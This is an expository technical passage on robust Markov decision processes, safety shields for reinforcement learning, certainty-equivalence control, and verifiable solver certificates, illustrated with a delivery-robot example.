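Worst-case planning also favors actions with more data. If the company had so few records of Slow trips that the upper limit for Slow was above 0.0076, Fast would have the better worst case and the planner would choose it. The guaranteed value of 45.7 would be correct, but the robot would lose 22.5 compared with always Slow and would probably break within 100 steps.

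### When nature chooses separately

The worst-case equation assumes that nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. This property, (s, a)-rectangularity, makes planning tractable by letting the planner solve a small minimization separately for each state and action. It also means that some optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness, as Suilen and Pérez (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*.

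But the assumption can be too pessimistic. Suppose the robot alternates between two corridors, and one of them has a polished floor, but nobody knows which. A Slow step has a breakdown probability of 0.002 on the polished floor and 0.0005 on the other. Whichever corridor is polished, the chance of a breakdown within 100 steps is 11.8 percent. A rectangular set can't express the constraint that exactly one floor is polished, so the worst case has both polished and the bound rises to 18.1 percent.

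Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that without this assumption, finding the best policy for a general uncertainty set is NP-hard. They also studied a compromise called s-rectangularity, in which nature chooses separately for each state but jointly for all the actions there. The best policy may then have to randomize. For example, if nature can make either of two actions fail but not both, a policy that always picks the same action can fail every time, while one that picks by coin flip fails only half the time.

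*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) recovers some of the lost precision by using known relationships between the probabilities. Suppose the engineer knows that Fast is exactly ten times as risky as Slow. The upper limit of 0.012 for Fast then implies an upper limit of 0.0012 for Slow. With no new data, the guaranteed value rises from 66.8 to 71.5 and the bound on breakdowns falls from 18.1 to 11.3 percent.

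In larger models, a set with many such relations is no longer rectangular. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enclose it in a slightly larger rectangular set that still contains the truth and that a planner can handle. They tested this on six problem families, the largest with 1.7 million states, and report substantially tighter bounds than separate intervals give.

### The cost of exact worst-case planning

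A guarantee over many models would be less useful if the planner could only approximate the worst case, because the approximation would reintroduce solver error. Several results from 2026 show that exact solutions are practical to compute for rectangular sets.

The main algorithm, robust policy iteration, alternates between computing the current policy's worst-case value and switching to better actions. Suilen and Pérez prove that it takes polynomial time for (s, a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities if the discount factor is fixed. For sets in which each probability can differ from its estimate by up to a given amount, *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves the stronger result that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the problem, however many digits the probabilities have. Zhong and Ye extend this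 result to general intervals and to sets based on the Wasserstein distance. They also construct a single linear program whose solutions give the exact worst-case value and every optimal policy.

The fixed discount factor matters because planning gets harder as the horizon grows. Suilen and Pérez show that an algorithm that ran in polynomial time for every discount factor would also solve parity games, a type of infinite game on a graph for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. With s-rectangular sets, Zhong and Ye show that the optimal value can be irrational even if every number in the problem is a fraction, so a linear program with fractional inputs can't always represent it exactly. The running time is also polynomial only in the size of the transition table, which is enormous for a robot with thirty sensors.

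### From a log to a set of models

The simplest way to build an uncertainty set is to count outcomes. If an action led to a particular next state in k of N trials, the estimated probability is k/N, and the standard Clopper–Pearson formula gives limits around it. At 95 percent confidence, eight breakdowns in 8,000 Slow steps give limits of about 0.0004 and 0.002, and two breakdowns in 600 Fast steps give limits of about 0.0004 and 0.012.

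A planner that treated these frequencies as the true probabilities would set Fast's breakdown probability at 0.0033, always choose Fast and lose 22.5. The worst-case planner uses the upper limits and chooses Slow.

Each interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one of the two misses is up to 10 percent. To keep the total chance of a miss within δ, engineers usually divide δ equally among all the transitions. A warehouse model with 1,000 states, four actions and five possible next states for each action has 20,000 transitions. For 95 percent confidence in the whole model, each interval can have at most a 0.0000025 chance of missing.

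This stricter standard requires fewer additional trials than one might expect. To show that an event has a probability of at most 0.002, an engineer needs about 1,840 trials without the event at 95 percent confidence, and about 6,800 at the stricter level. The total increases much more because every combination of state and action needs its own trials. With 4,000 combinations, the stricter level requires about 27 million trials.

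The width of the interval also depends on the formula used to compute it. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality because it is simple, and acknowledge that other methods may give tighter intervals. Hoeffding's margin is √(ln(2/δ)/2N) whatever the observed frequency, so it can be far too wide for rare accidents. For the robot's 8,000 Slow steps, it gives an upper limit of 0.016 instead of 0.002, which raises the bound on the probability of a breakdown within 100 steps from about 18 to 80 percent.

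If nobody has tried an action, its probability intervals run from 0 to 1 and allow any outcome. A next state that has never appeared in the log is a harder problem. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no number of trials can prove a transition is impossible. The two solutions are to assume that engineers already know which transitions can occur, or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.0001, ruling out an unseen transition at 95 percent confidence takes at least 37,000 trials of the action. Neither assumption comes from the data, and the missing tie-break in Aguilar Martín's chess variant would have violated the first.

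### When the truth is outside the set

The stated confidence assumes that the trials are independent and that deployment resembles the period when the log was made. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) distinguishes uncertain probabilities that stay fixed over time from those that can change. The robot's guarantee covers both cases, so it holds even if Slow's breakdown probability varies from day to day, as long as it never exceeds 0.002.

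Larger changes void the guarantee. In the warehouse where a Slow robot breaks only on wet steps, with probability 0.01, one step in ten is wet in summer, so the average breakdown probability is 0.001 per step. If half the steps are wet in winter, the average rises to 0.005 and the chance of a breakdown within 100 steps rises to 39 percent, more than twice the guaranteed limit. More summer data would not help, because it would only narrow the interval around the summer average.

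Leaving wetness out of the state description can break the guarantee even if the climate never changes. Suppose the floor stays wet or dry for days at a time. On a wet day, the robot has a 63 percent chance of breaking within 100 steps, but a model with only one working state gives an upper limit of 18.1 percent. A log of 8,000 steps from a dry spell contains no breakdowns and gives an upper limit of 0.0005 on the chance of a breakdown per step, half the true long-run average. This limit is too low because the calculation treats the steps as independent trials, when they are closer to a single observation of dry weather.

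Separate intervals can't reveal such mistakes, because the observed frequencies always lie inside them. The sets that Schnitzer and colleagues build can, because they may turn out to be empty. Suppose the limits for Fast were 0.03 and 0.05. If Fast is ten times as risky as Slow, Slow's probability must be between 0.003 and 0.005, but the upper limit from Slow's own data is 0.002. No model satisfies both constraints, so the set is empty. If the assumed relation were correct, this would happen with probability at most δ, so an empty set is evidence against the relation. The test can expose conflicts within the log, but detecting that winter has arrived requires checks while the robot runs.

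Other agents are another source of change; He and Parker extend interval models to several agents that act at the same time, and plan against the worst probabilities for all of them. When agents have different goals, each model may have a stable combination of strategies even though no single combination is stable in every model.

### Promising only an improvement

Sometimes a company already has a policy, the baseline, and just wants assurance that a new one is no worse. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) defines a policy as safe if its true expected reward is at least the baseline's.

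The usual test accepts a new policy if its worst-case value is at least the baseline's best-case value. This can reject obvious improvements. Suppose every delivery starts on a ramp that breaks the robot with an unknown probability between 0 and 30 percent. After the ramp, the baseline is worth 70 and the new policy 80. The new policy's overall value is then between 56 and 80, and the baseline's is between 49 and 70. The test rejects the new policy because 56 is less than 70, and it would reject the baseline compared with itself because 49 is less than 70.

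Petrik and colleagues compare both policies in the same model and choose the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement:

max over π of min over M in the set of [J(π, M) − J(baseline, M)].

In the ramp example, the guaranteed improvement is 7. The result is never negative, since keeping the baseline gives an improvement of exactly 0. The bound on the remaining loss uses model errors averaged over the states that the optimal and baseline policies visit, whereas the bound for planning in a single estimated model uses the largest error anywhere.

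However, this problem is NP-hard even with a rectangular set, because the same model must now apply to both policies. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the baseline's transition probabilities as exactly known, which turns the task into an ordinary robust MDP. This is reasonable if the baseline produced the log. For example, if a long record of an always Fast robot shows that its value is 50.3, switching to always Slow guarantees a gain of at least 16.5. If the baseline's probabilities are uncertain, the guarantee no longer follows.

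"Safe" here refers only to reward, so a policy that matches the dangerous always-Fast baseline counts as safe. Galesloot and colleagues make the same criticism of SPIBB, a practical method that copies the baseline wherever the log contains too few examples and uses the estimated model to optimize the policy elsewhere.

Another method, DUIPI, penalizes uncertainty. It estimates how much each action's value could vary because of limited data and subtracts a penalty for this. Worst-case planning can also be written as a penalty. In the robot's case, it gives the same result as planning with the observed frequencies and deducting

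γ × (upper limit − observed frequency) × V(working)

from the reward at each step. With the log described above, the deduction is 0.07 for Slow and 0.57 for Fast. A penalty at least this large gives a lower bound on the true value whenever the limits are right. A penalty based on variance may work well in practice, but someone has to show that it is large enough before an auditor can treat the result as a bound.

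### Blocking actions that look unsafe

A shield is a filter that blocks any action by an agent that a model rates as too dangerous. The agent can use any learned policy, however approximate, because the safety claim depends on the shield and its model.

Early shields required a known or conservative model of everything relevant to safety. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead simulated the agent's next steps in a learned world model. They acknowledge that this gives up the strict guarantees of earlier shields, though they prove a bound for sufficiently accurate models. About 740 simulated runs are enough to estimate the chance of an accident within 100 steps to within 10 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, provided the model misplaces at most 0.001 of probability per step in any state. Running more simulations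 can't establish that the model is this accurate.

Galesloot and colleagues build their shield from an interval MDP, using a fixed log and a list of unsafe states. They assume they know which transitions are possible. The shield allows an action if, even in the worst case, the agent could still reach its target safely with probability above 1 − θ. They added the shield to SPIBB and DUIPI and ran each experiment 1,000 times on four problems.

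The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded agents with little data stayed out of the holes but failed to reach the goal. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well.

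This kind of shield has a serious gap, because it ignores risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the shield must keep the chance of a breakdown within the next 100 steps below 20 percent. One Fast step followed by 99 Slow ones has a worst-case breakdown chance of 19.0 percent, so the shield allows Fast. At the next step, the same calculation allows Fast again. The robot can therefore travel Fast all the way, with a true breakdown probability of 63 percent, and the shield never blocks an action.

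Hamel-De le Court and colleagues close the gap with a violation budget. The shield starts with the total probability of harm that the specification permits and deducts the worst-case risk of each action. With a budget of 20 percent for a 100-step delivery, the robot could plan two Fast steps but not three. They prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the budget in the real world if the uncertainty set contains the true model. They also prove that, under mild conditions, some allowed policy earns almost as much reward as any policy that is safe for every model in the set.

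The experiments used three environments, each in two versions, and up to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level whenever they could be built, while a shield based on observed frequencies often missed it with small or moderate samples. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build a robust shield. Each measurement covered only 45 episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds. Even if none of those episodes had a violation, the true violation rate could be 6 percent, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the tests.

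Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also relied on a simulator to sample every action in every state. Gathering such data with a real robot would cause breakdowns. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a cautious shield and rebuilds it every 1,000 episodes from the agent's experience. The agent ignores the shield and acts at random in 5 percent of steps, because otherwise it may never collect the data to show that a blocked action is safe. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the actions closest to the safest one.

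They tested the method in five environments, with 100 repetitions per setting. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, and in "gravity" it collects rewards near a gravity well. The table gives the final policies' average reward and share of unsafe episodes by how far ahead the shield looks.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
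|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Without a shield, 99.2 percent of episodes in gravity were unsafe, so even a shield with a short horizon helped considerably. But in crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead gave no protection from a risk that extended over 100 steps.

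In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, 8.3 percent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, although the shield's limit on risk was 5 percent. The default method for estimating the intervals has no guarantee for finite data, and in this task the shield mostly had to fall back on the least bad actions. According to Brorholt and colleagues, the poor result arose because the agent found an imperfect route early on, its intervals narrowed there, and the shield then kept the agent on that route because every less explored alternative looked worse. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes to 12.9 percent.

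## What has control engineering learned from trusting a fitted model?

Robust planning accounts for every model that fits the data. Control engineers more often fit a single model, treat it as the truth and compute the best controller for it. This approach is called certainty equivalence, and Hardt and Recht describe it as standard engineering practice. The engineer who treated the robot's observed breakdown frequencies as the true probabilities was using it too.

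### Planning for the average

The idea came from factory planning. Around 1950, the US Air Force and the Office of Naval Research paid a team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology to study how firms should set production and employment when demand is uncertain. According to Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, the team had to deliver a rule that a middle manager could set up in a few hours with a desk calculator, and that someone without mathematical training could recalculate in five minutes each month. These limits ruled out planning for every possible course of demand.

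Herbert Simon proved in 1956 that if costs are quadratic, a planner can replace uncertain demand with its expected value and still make the best decision. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) gave conditions under which the same holds for the first decision of a multi-period plan.

A small control problem shows why this works. Let x be the delivery robot's distance from the center of a corridor, u its steering correction and w a random bump that averages zero. Then

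next x = ax + u + w,

and each step costs x² + u². Suppose the future cost from any position is Px² plus a constant. After the robot steers, the expected future cost is, apart from that constant,

P × average of (ax + u + w)² = P(ax + u)² + P × average of w².

The cross term, 2P(ax + u)w, averages to zero. The term for the bumps doesn't contain u, so it can't affect the choice of steering. Bumps raise the average penalty, but the best correction is the same as on a smooth floor. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli, 2014) gives the same argument for systems with many variables.

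They also show that the theorem can fail under constraints. If the robot must stay away from a wall, the theorem may hold only in part of the corridor, and Chuang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such regions. In their model of a heated building, the region covered the entire operating range. With other kinds of cost or choice, planning for the average can be a serious mistake. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* include a problem in which the uncertain quantity is almost always −1 and very rarely a huge positive number, averaging 0. Planning for 0 gives a cost nearly three times the optimum. The theorem also doesn't cover the choice between Fast and Slow, because the robot either breaks or doesn't, so there is no average outcome to plan for.

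### From noise to a wrong model

Simon and Theil assumed that the planner knows the system exactly, apart from the random disturbances, a point Hansen and Sargent (2004) stress in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*. The theorem allows the robot to ignore the bumps, but it doesn't cover the case where the robot has the wrong value of a. Engineers use the name "certainty equivalence" both for ignoring the bumps and for treating an estimate of a as exact, although Simon's proof covers only the first.

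Suppose the true value of a is 1.1, so a robot that doesn't steer gets 10 percent further off-center at each step, and the bumps have variance 1. Solving Bellman's equation for the average cost per step gives

P = (a² + √(a⁴ + 4))/2, with steering u = −kx, where k = aP/(1 + P).

Each step then multiplies the robot's existing distance by 1.1 − k. If this factor is between −1 and 1, the system is stable and its true average cost is (1 + k²)/(1 − (1.1 − k)²). Otherwise the distance grows without limit. The table shows the results when the engineer computes k from different estimates of a.

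| Estimate of a | Steering gain k | Cost predicted by the model | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 1.01 | unlimited |
| 0.3 | 0.153 | 1.05 | 9.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.266 | 1.13 | 3.52 |
| 1.0 | 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.800 |
| 1.1 (correct) | 0.703 | 1.77 | 1.774 |
| 1.15 | 0.748 | 1.86 | 1.780 |
| 1.2 | 0.794 | 1.95 | 1.799 |

Small errors in the estimate add little to the cost. An estimate of 1.15 adds 0.006, and doubling the error to 0.1 roughly quadruples the addition, to 0.025. But an estimate below about 0.2 or above about 2.44 makes the system unstable. The worst controller in the table, which uses an estimate of 0.15, also has the lowest predicted cost, 1.01, even though the robot drifts steadily into the wall.

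Even when the controller is good, the model predicts its cost only roughly. For the estimates of 1.15 and 1.2, the predicted cost is off by 0.08 and 0.15, many times the extra cost caused by the estimation error. An auditor who compares predicted with measured cost might therefore reject a nearly optimal controller.

### Why small errors are so cheap

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that this pattern extends to the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which is the steering problem with any number of variables. If every part of the estimated dynamics is accurate to within ε, and ε is small enough, the extra cost grows only with ε².

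The reason is that the cost curve is flat at its lowest point. A small error in a produces a proportional error in k, but near the best k, a small change in steering barely affects the cost. For the robot, a formula that Mania and colleagues use in their proof gives the extra cost exactly:

extra cost = (k − 0.703)² × 2.774 / (1 − (1.1 − k)²).

Small errors do little harm because of the squared term. The denominator falls to zero as the share 1.1 − k approaches 1, which explains the instability.

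Errors have a different effect when the robot chooses between Fast and Slow. It can't steer slightly wrong in that problem, so the loss is zero until the error changes its choice, and then the loss jumps to 22.5.

Mania and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Dean and colleagues, who designed a controller that allows for the model error. The bound for that robust controller grows with ε, so certainty equivalence has the better guarantee when ε is small. However, ε must be much smaller to guarantee that certainty equivalence is stable at all. For the robot, the theorem by Mania and colleagues applies only if the estimate is within about 0.0004 of 1.1, while the theorem for the robust controller allows errors of up to 0.07. Both conditions are conservative, since the table shows that far larger errors can be harmless. The robust guarantee is also loose. For an error of 0.05,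 its main term allows an extra cost of 2.5, more than the entire optimal cost.

Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when the uncertainty is moderate. Dean and colleagues had already found in experiments that certainty equivalence did better with accurate estimates and was more fragile with poor ones.

Because the extra cost scales with ε², the controller also needs less data. Estimation error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data halves ε and cuts the extra cost to a quarter. The same advantage appears when a controller learns while it operates. It can act on its current estimate and keep learning about the dynamics by adding random steering that it gradually reduces. Its regret, the total extra cost compared with the best controller, then grows roughly as √T over T steps. For the robust controller, the known bound grows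 as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000 over a million steps. Hardt and Recht note that the √T rate is optimal, a result that Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020.

In finite MDPs, too, fitting a model and planning exactly in it uses data almost as efficiently as possible, as Jamieson explained in slides. Hardt and Recht add that some methods based on Q-learning are equally efficient there, but in 2021 they knew of no competitive alternative to fitting a model for LQR.

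### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

These results assume the model is close to the truth. Control engineers also want to know how wrong a model can be before the system becomes unstable. A common measure is the gain margin, the range over which an actuator's real strength can differ from its modeled strength without causing instability.

In the 1970s, Safonov and Athans showed that in continuous time, an optimal linear quadratic controller that measures the full state remains stable even if its actuators are half or twice as strong as the model assumes. But most real systems measure only part of the state, through noisy sensors. For these systems, the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter and then acts as if the estimate were exact. This is certainty equivalence again, and it is optimal if the model is correct.

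Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins this controller guarantees. The abstract consists of three words: "There are none." Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. Let q be the weight on the state in the cost function and σ the strength of the random disturbances. If the actuator is m times as strong as in the model, the system can be stable only if

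(m − 1)df < 1 and 2(1 − m)df < d + f − 4,

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). With q and σ both 60, d and f are both 10. The system then becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1 percent stronger or 8 percent weaker than the model assumes. Larger values of q and σ make the margin as small as one likes.

Hardt and Recht explain that with a correct model, the estimation error affects the steering, but the steering doesn't affect the estimation error, because the filter predicts the effect of each command exactly. If the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, every command also disturbs the estimate, and the two errors can amplify each other. Suppose that at each step one error would shrink to 90 percent of its size on its own, the other would shrink to 80 percent, and all of the second is added to the first. Adding just over 2 percent of the first to the second at each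 step is then enough to make both grow forever.

In a similar example, Hardt and Recht find that a better sensor makes the system more fragile. When the sensor noise is small, the optimal filter relies more heavily on the model of the disturbances, so the mismatch does more damage. Doyle's margins also shrink when the designer assumes stronger disturbances, although many engineers had thought this assumption would make a controller more robust.

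Measuring the full state doesn't always help either. Hardt and Recht describe a system whose state consists of its last two inputs. The objective penalizes any difference between them but doesn't penalize control effort, so the best action is to repeat the last input. If the actuator is 1 percent stronger than the model assumes, each repetition is 1 percent larger than the one before, and after 1,000 steps the input has grown about 21,000-fold. Penalizing control effort makes the system more stable but worsens its performance on the original objective.

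Mania and colleagues also proved an ε² bound for LQG. This is consistent with Doyle's result because the bound holds only when ε is small enough, and how small depends on the system. In Doyle's example, ε has to be tiny. No margin holds for all LQG controllers, so Doyle told engineers to test the margin of each design. An auditor can repeat this test, which only requires varying the actuator strength in the model and checking for stability.

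### Dynamics that the model leaves out

A wrong value of a is a parameter error, which more data can correct. A missing part of the system is worse. Suppose the engineer knows that a is exactly 1.1 but doesn't know that steering corrections take effect two steps late. The real system is then stable only if k is between 0.1 and 0.59. The model's optimal k is 0.703, so the robot swings wider and wider from side to side.

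Adaptive controllers do not solve this problem, even though they keep adjusting their parameters while the system runs. Many had proofs of stability, but the proofs assumed that the model had the right structure. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) examined a wide class of these algorithms, mathematically and in simulations, on systems with fast dynamics that the model omitted. They found that the algorithms could become unstable.

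A follow-up, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), traces the failure to the rule that adjusts the parameters. The rule keeps changing them as long as there is an error. A persistent disturbance can leave an error that no setting removes, so the controller may keep raising its gain until it excites the dynamics the model omits. Commands that oscillate at certain frequencies can have the same effect.

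The steering problem shows how this could happen. If corrections arrive one step late, the system is stable for k between 0.1 and 1, and k starts at 0.703. But if a steady crosswind leads the adaptive rule to raise k above 1, the robot swings more and more widely. The larger errors then cause the rule to adjust k further.

When a journal published Rohrs and colleagues' paper in 1985, the editor noted that specialists had been discussing it for years, and others were already working on fixes. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) describes five ways adaptive controllers can become unstable, including parameter drift, and gives conditions under which a modified controller avoids them. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues still called robustness to unmodeled dynamics a long-standing problem. They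 solved it for linear systems whose state the controller can measure, by keeping the adaptive parameter within a fixed range.

In the steering example, capping k at 0.95 would prevent the instability caused by a one-step delay. The same cap would not be enough for a two-step delay, so whoever sets it must know something about what the model leaves out.

### Skipping the model

If the model is the weak point, an engineer could try to design the controller directly from data, which is called direct data-driven control. Fitting a model first is the indirect approach. Q-learning is one direct method, since it learns a Q-function without a model, but Hardt and Recht argue that it wastes data when the state has many dimensions. If a robot records 20 numbers at each step, a model can learn from all 20, while Q-learning learns from only one, the updated estimate of future cost.

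Direct methods for linear systems instead use the fact that sums and multiples of past behavior are also possible behavior. Suppose the robot moved from 1 to 1.1 without steering in one logged step, and from 0 to 1 with a correction of 1 in another. To predict the next position from 2 with a correction of −1, the controller doubles the first record and subtracts the second. This gives the correct answer, 1.2, without estimating a.

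The method can exploit noise in the data just as a planner exploits errors in a model. Suppose the log contains two trips that started at 1 without steering, one ending at 1.0 and the other at 1.2. Six times the first minus five times the second gives a trip that starts at 1 and ends at 0, so the controller would predict that it can return to the center without steering. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights on the trips. With a strong penalty, the controller gives each trip a weight of one half and predicts 1.1, the same answer as an ordinary least-squares fit.

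Dörfler and colleagues have shown that this connection is general for linear systems: direct methods with suitable penalties are relaxed versions of the indirect approach, and the penalty implicitly fits a model. They also suggest that the looser fit may explain why direct methods often work well on nonlinear systems, where no linear model is right. The choice between direct and indirect methods is therefore partly one of degree. An explicit model still has an advantage for auditors, who can compare its parameters with new measurements, whereas a penalty weight has no true value to check it against.

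### Nonlinear systems and hidden states

Most real systems are neither linear nor fully observed. Bozkurt and colleagues proved a weighted bound in 2024 that covers nonlinear systems with unbounded costs. To apply it to LQR, they require, among other things, that the real system under the model's policy never amplifies the state by more than a factor of √(1/γ) per step.

This condition allows some unstable systems. With γ = 0.9, the state could grow by 2 percent per step forever. The quadratic cost would then grow by 4 percent per step, but discounting shrinks it by 10 percent, so the total stays finite. A bound on discounted cost therefore doesn't guarantee stability.

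*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that knows the dynamics but can't see the full state. The agent estimates the state by any method, then takes the action that would be best if the estimate were exact. This is attractive because finding even an approximately optimal policy here is intractable in general. The paper's bound on the extra cost depends on the worst-case expected estimation error and on how smoothly costs and dynamics change with the state.

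The bound on the extra cost depends heavily on the system's stability. Suppose the estimate is off by one centimeter on average, and the cost changes by at most 1 per meter. If the distance between two nearby states halves with each step, the bound is 0.68 over 10 steps and about 4 over 50. If the distance grows by 10 percent with each step, as in the steering problem without corrections, the bound is 2.7 over 10 steps and about 470 over 50.

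Bozkurt and colleagues also point out a weakness that greater smoothness would not fix. A certainty-equivalent policy never gives up reward to learn the true state, because it already treats its estimate as the truth. A delivery robot using such a policy would never stop to test its brakes, however uncertain its estimate of their condition.

### Average cost or worst-case stability

The arguments for and against certainty equivalence concern different properties of a controller. Mania and colleagues ask how well it performs on average when the model is nearly right, whereas Doyle, and separately Rohrs and colleagues, ask whether a mismatch between model and system could cause instability. A controller can perform very well on average when the model is nearly right and still be prone to instability under a mismatch.

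Hansen and Sargent describe a robust variant that shows the trade-off. The agent still optimizes as if its forecasts were certain, but makes them with a deliberately pessimistic model. An imaginary opponent chooses the distortion, much as nature picks the worst probabilities in a robust MDP, and incurs a penalty for it. Suppose the opponent can push the robot off-center at each step, with a penalty of 10 times the square of the push. For an estimate of 1.1, the steering gain then rises from 0.703 to 0.762. The next table shows the average cost of both controllers when the true value of a differs from the estimate.

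| True value of a | Certainty equivalence | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.64 | 1.68 |
| 1.1 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| 1.2 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| 1.4 | 2.90 | 2.67 |
| 1.6 | 7.62 | 5.32 |
| 1.72 | unlimited | 19.3 |

When the model is right, the robust controller does only 0.01 worse than the ordinary one. It helps when the robot drifts much faster than the engineer thought, and at 1.72 only the robust controller keeps the robot in the corridor. But it is robust only to the kind of error it was designed for. If corrections take effect two steps late, the gain must be below 0.59, and the robust controller exceeds that limit by more than the ordinary one does.

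## What can an auditor check by calculation, and what needs evidence?

An auditor can recompute a controller's gain margin from the model alone, but someone has to test the robot to find out whether its steering corrections arrive two steps late. Most safety claims require both calculation and evidence. Within a given model, an auditor can also check by calculation the planner's answer, the error in a learned value function, and the safety of a neural controller.

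### When "solved exactly" is wrong

Exact planning should leave no solver error, but standard tools can stop far from the right answer without any warning. Suppose that with each Slow step, the delivery robot reaches its customer with probability 0.009, breaks with probability 0.001, and otherwise keeps driving. One in ten trips then ends in a breakdown. To compute this chance, value iteration starts from x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x with

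0.001 + 0.99x.

Most tools stop when x changes by less than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, value iteration stops after the second round and returns 0.2 percent instead of 10 percent, because each round adds very little and hundreds of rounds remain.

*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives an example in which the true probability is 0.75. PRISM and Storm, two programs that compute the probabilities of events in MDPs, both returned 0.7248 with a tolerance of one in a million. A tolerance 100 times smaller gave 0.7497, but no tolerance guarantees a given accuracy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the remaining error is at most 99 times the last change in the estimate. The chance of an accident is usually calculated without a discount factor, so the error has no such limit.

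Interval iteration solves this problem by running the calculation twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The true probability always lies between the two results, so the tool can stop when they are close enough. This can be slow. The calculation for the robot's trip takes 619 rounds to reach an accuracy of 0.001, and Quatmann and Katoen's example took about 300,000 to reach 0.000001.

Their method, sound value iteration, also uses the runs that have already ended. After one round, 1 percent of the robot's trips have ended, a tenth of them in a breakdown. The other trips are back in the state they started from, so a tenth of them will end in a breakdown too. The total probability of a breakdown is 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.1, which is exact. In a model with many states, the share of runs that end in a breakdown depends on the state, so the algorithm uses the lowest and highest shares as bounds and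 tightens them as it runs. On a large set of benchmarks, it was about 20 percent faster on average.

Upper bounds can also get stuck when states form a cycle, as *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) explains. Suppose a robot can shuttle between two docks forever, and we want to calculate its best chance of reaching a charger. If both docks start with an upper bound of 1, each bound keeps the other at 1, no matter how many rounds we run. The usual remedy is to merge the docks into one state that keeps only the actions leading out of the cycle.

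Even a sound algorithm can be published or implemented with mistakes. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration had an omission that affected only one of 78 benchmark models, and that one tool's version of interval iteration diverged on some inputs. The paper presents a version of interval iteration with a computer-checked proof that covers even the rounding of numbers, and it ran about as fast as existing tools.

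### Checking the answer instead of the solver

An auditor doesn't have to trust the solver if its answer comes with a certificate. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates that take little more than one application of Bellman's equation to check. To prove an upper bound on the chance of an accident, the solver supplies a number for every state. The checker applies the equation once, and if no number increases, all of them are valid upper bounds.

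Suppose a solver reports 0.11 as an upper bound on the robot's chance of breaking before delivery. The checker computes 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.11 = 0.1099, which is below 0.11, so the bound holds. If the solver had stopped early and reported 0.002, the checker would get 0.00298, which is higher, and reject it. The test works because a higher input to the equation never gives a lower output. If a bound passes, applying the equation to any value below it can't give a result above it. Value iteration starts at 0, so its values never exceed the bound, and neither does the true probability they approach.

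Lower bounds need further proof, because the values of two docks in a cycle could again depend only on each other. The certificate therefore also gives each state a rank, which limits its distance from the target and proves that the agent can reach the target.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method correct in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to generate a verified checker. Using two algorithms in Storm, they solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as solving the problem exactly without one, or 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. The checker usually took less than 30 seconds on models with up to a million states. The solver usually ran out of time on models with more than ten million states. For comparison, a robot with thirty on/off sensors has about a billion states.

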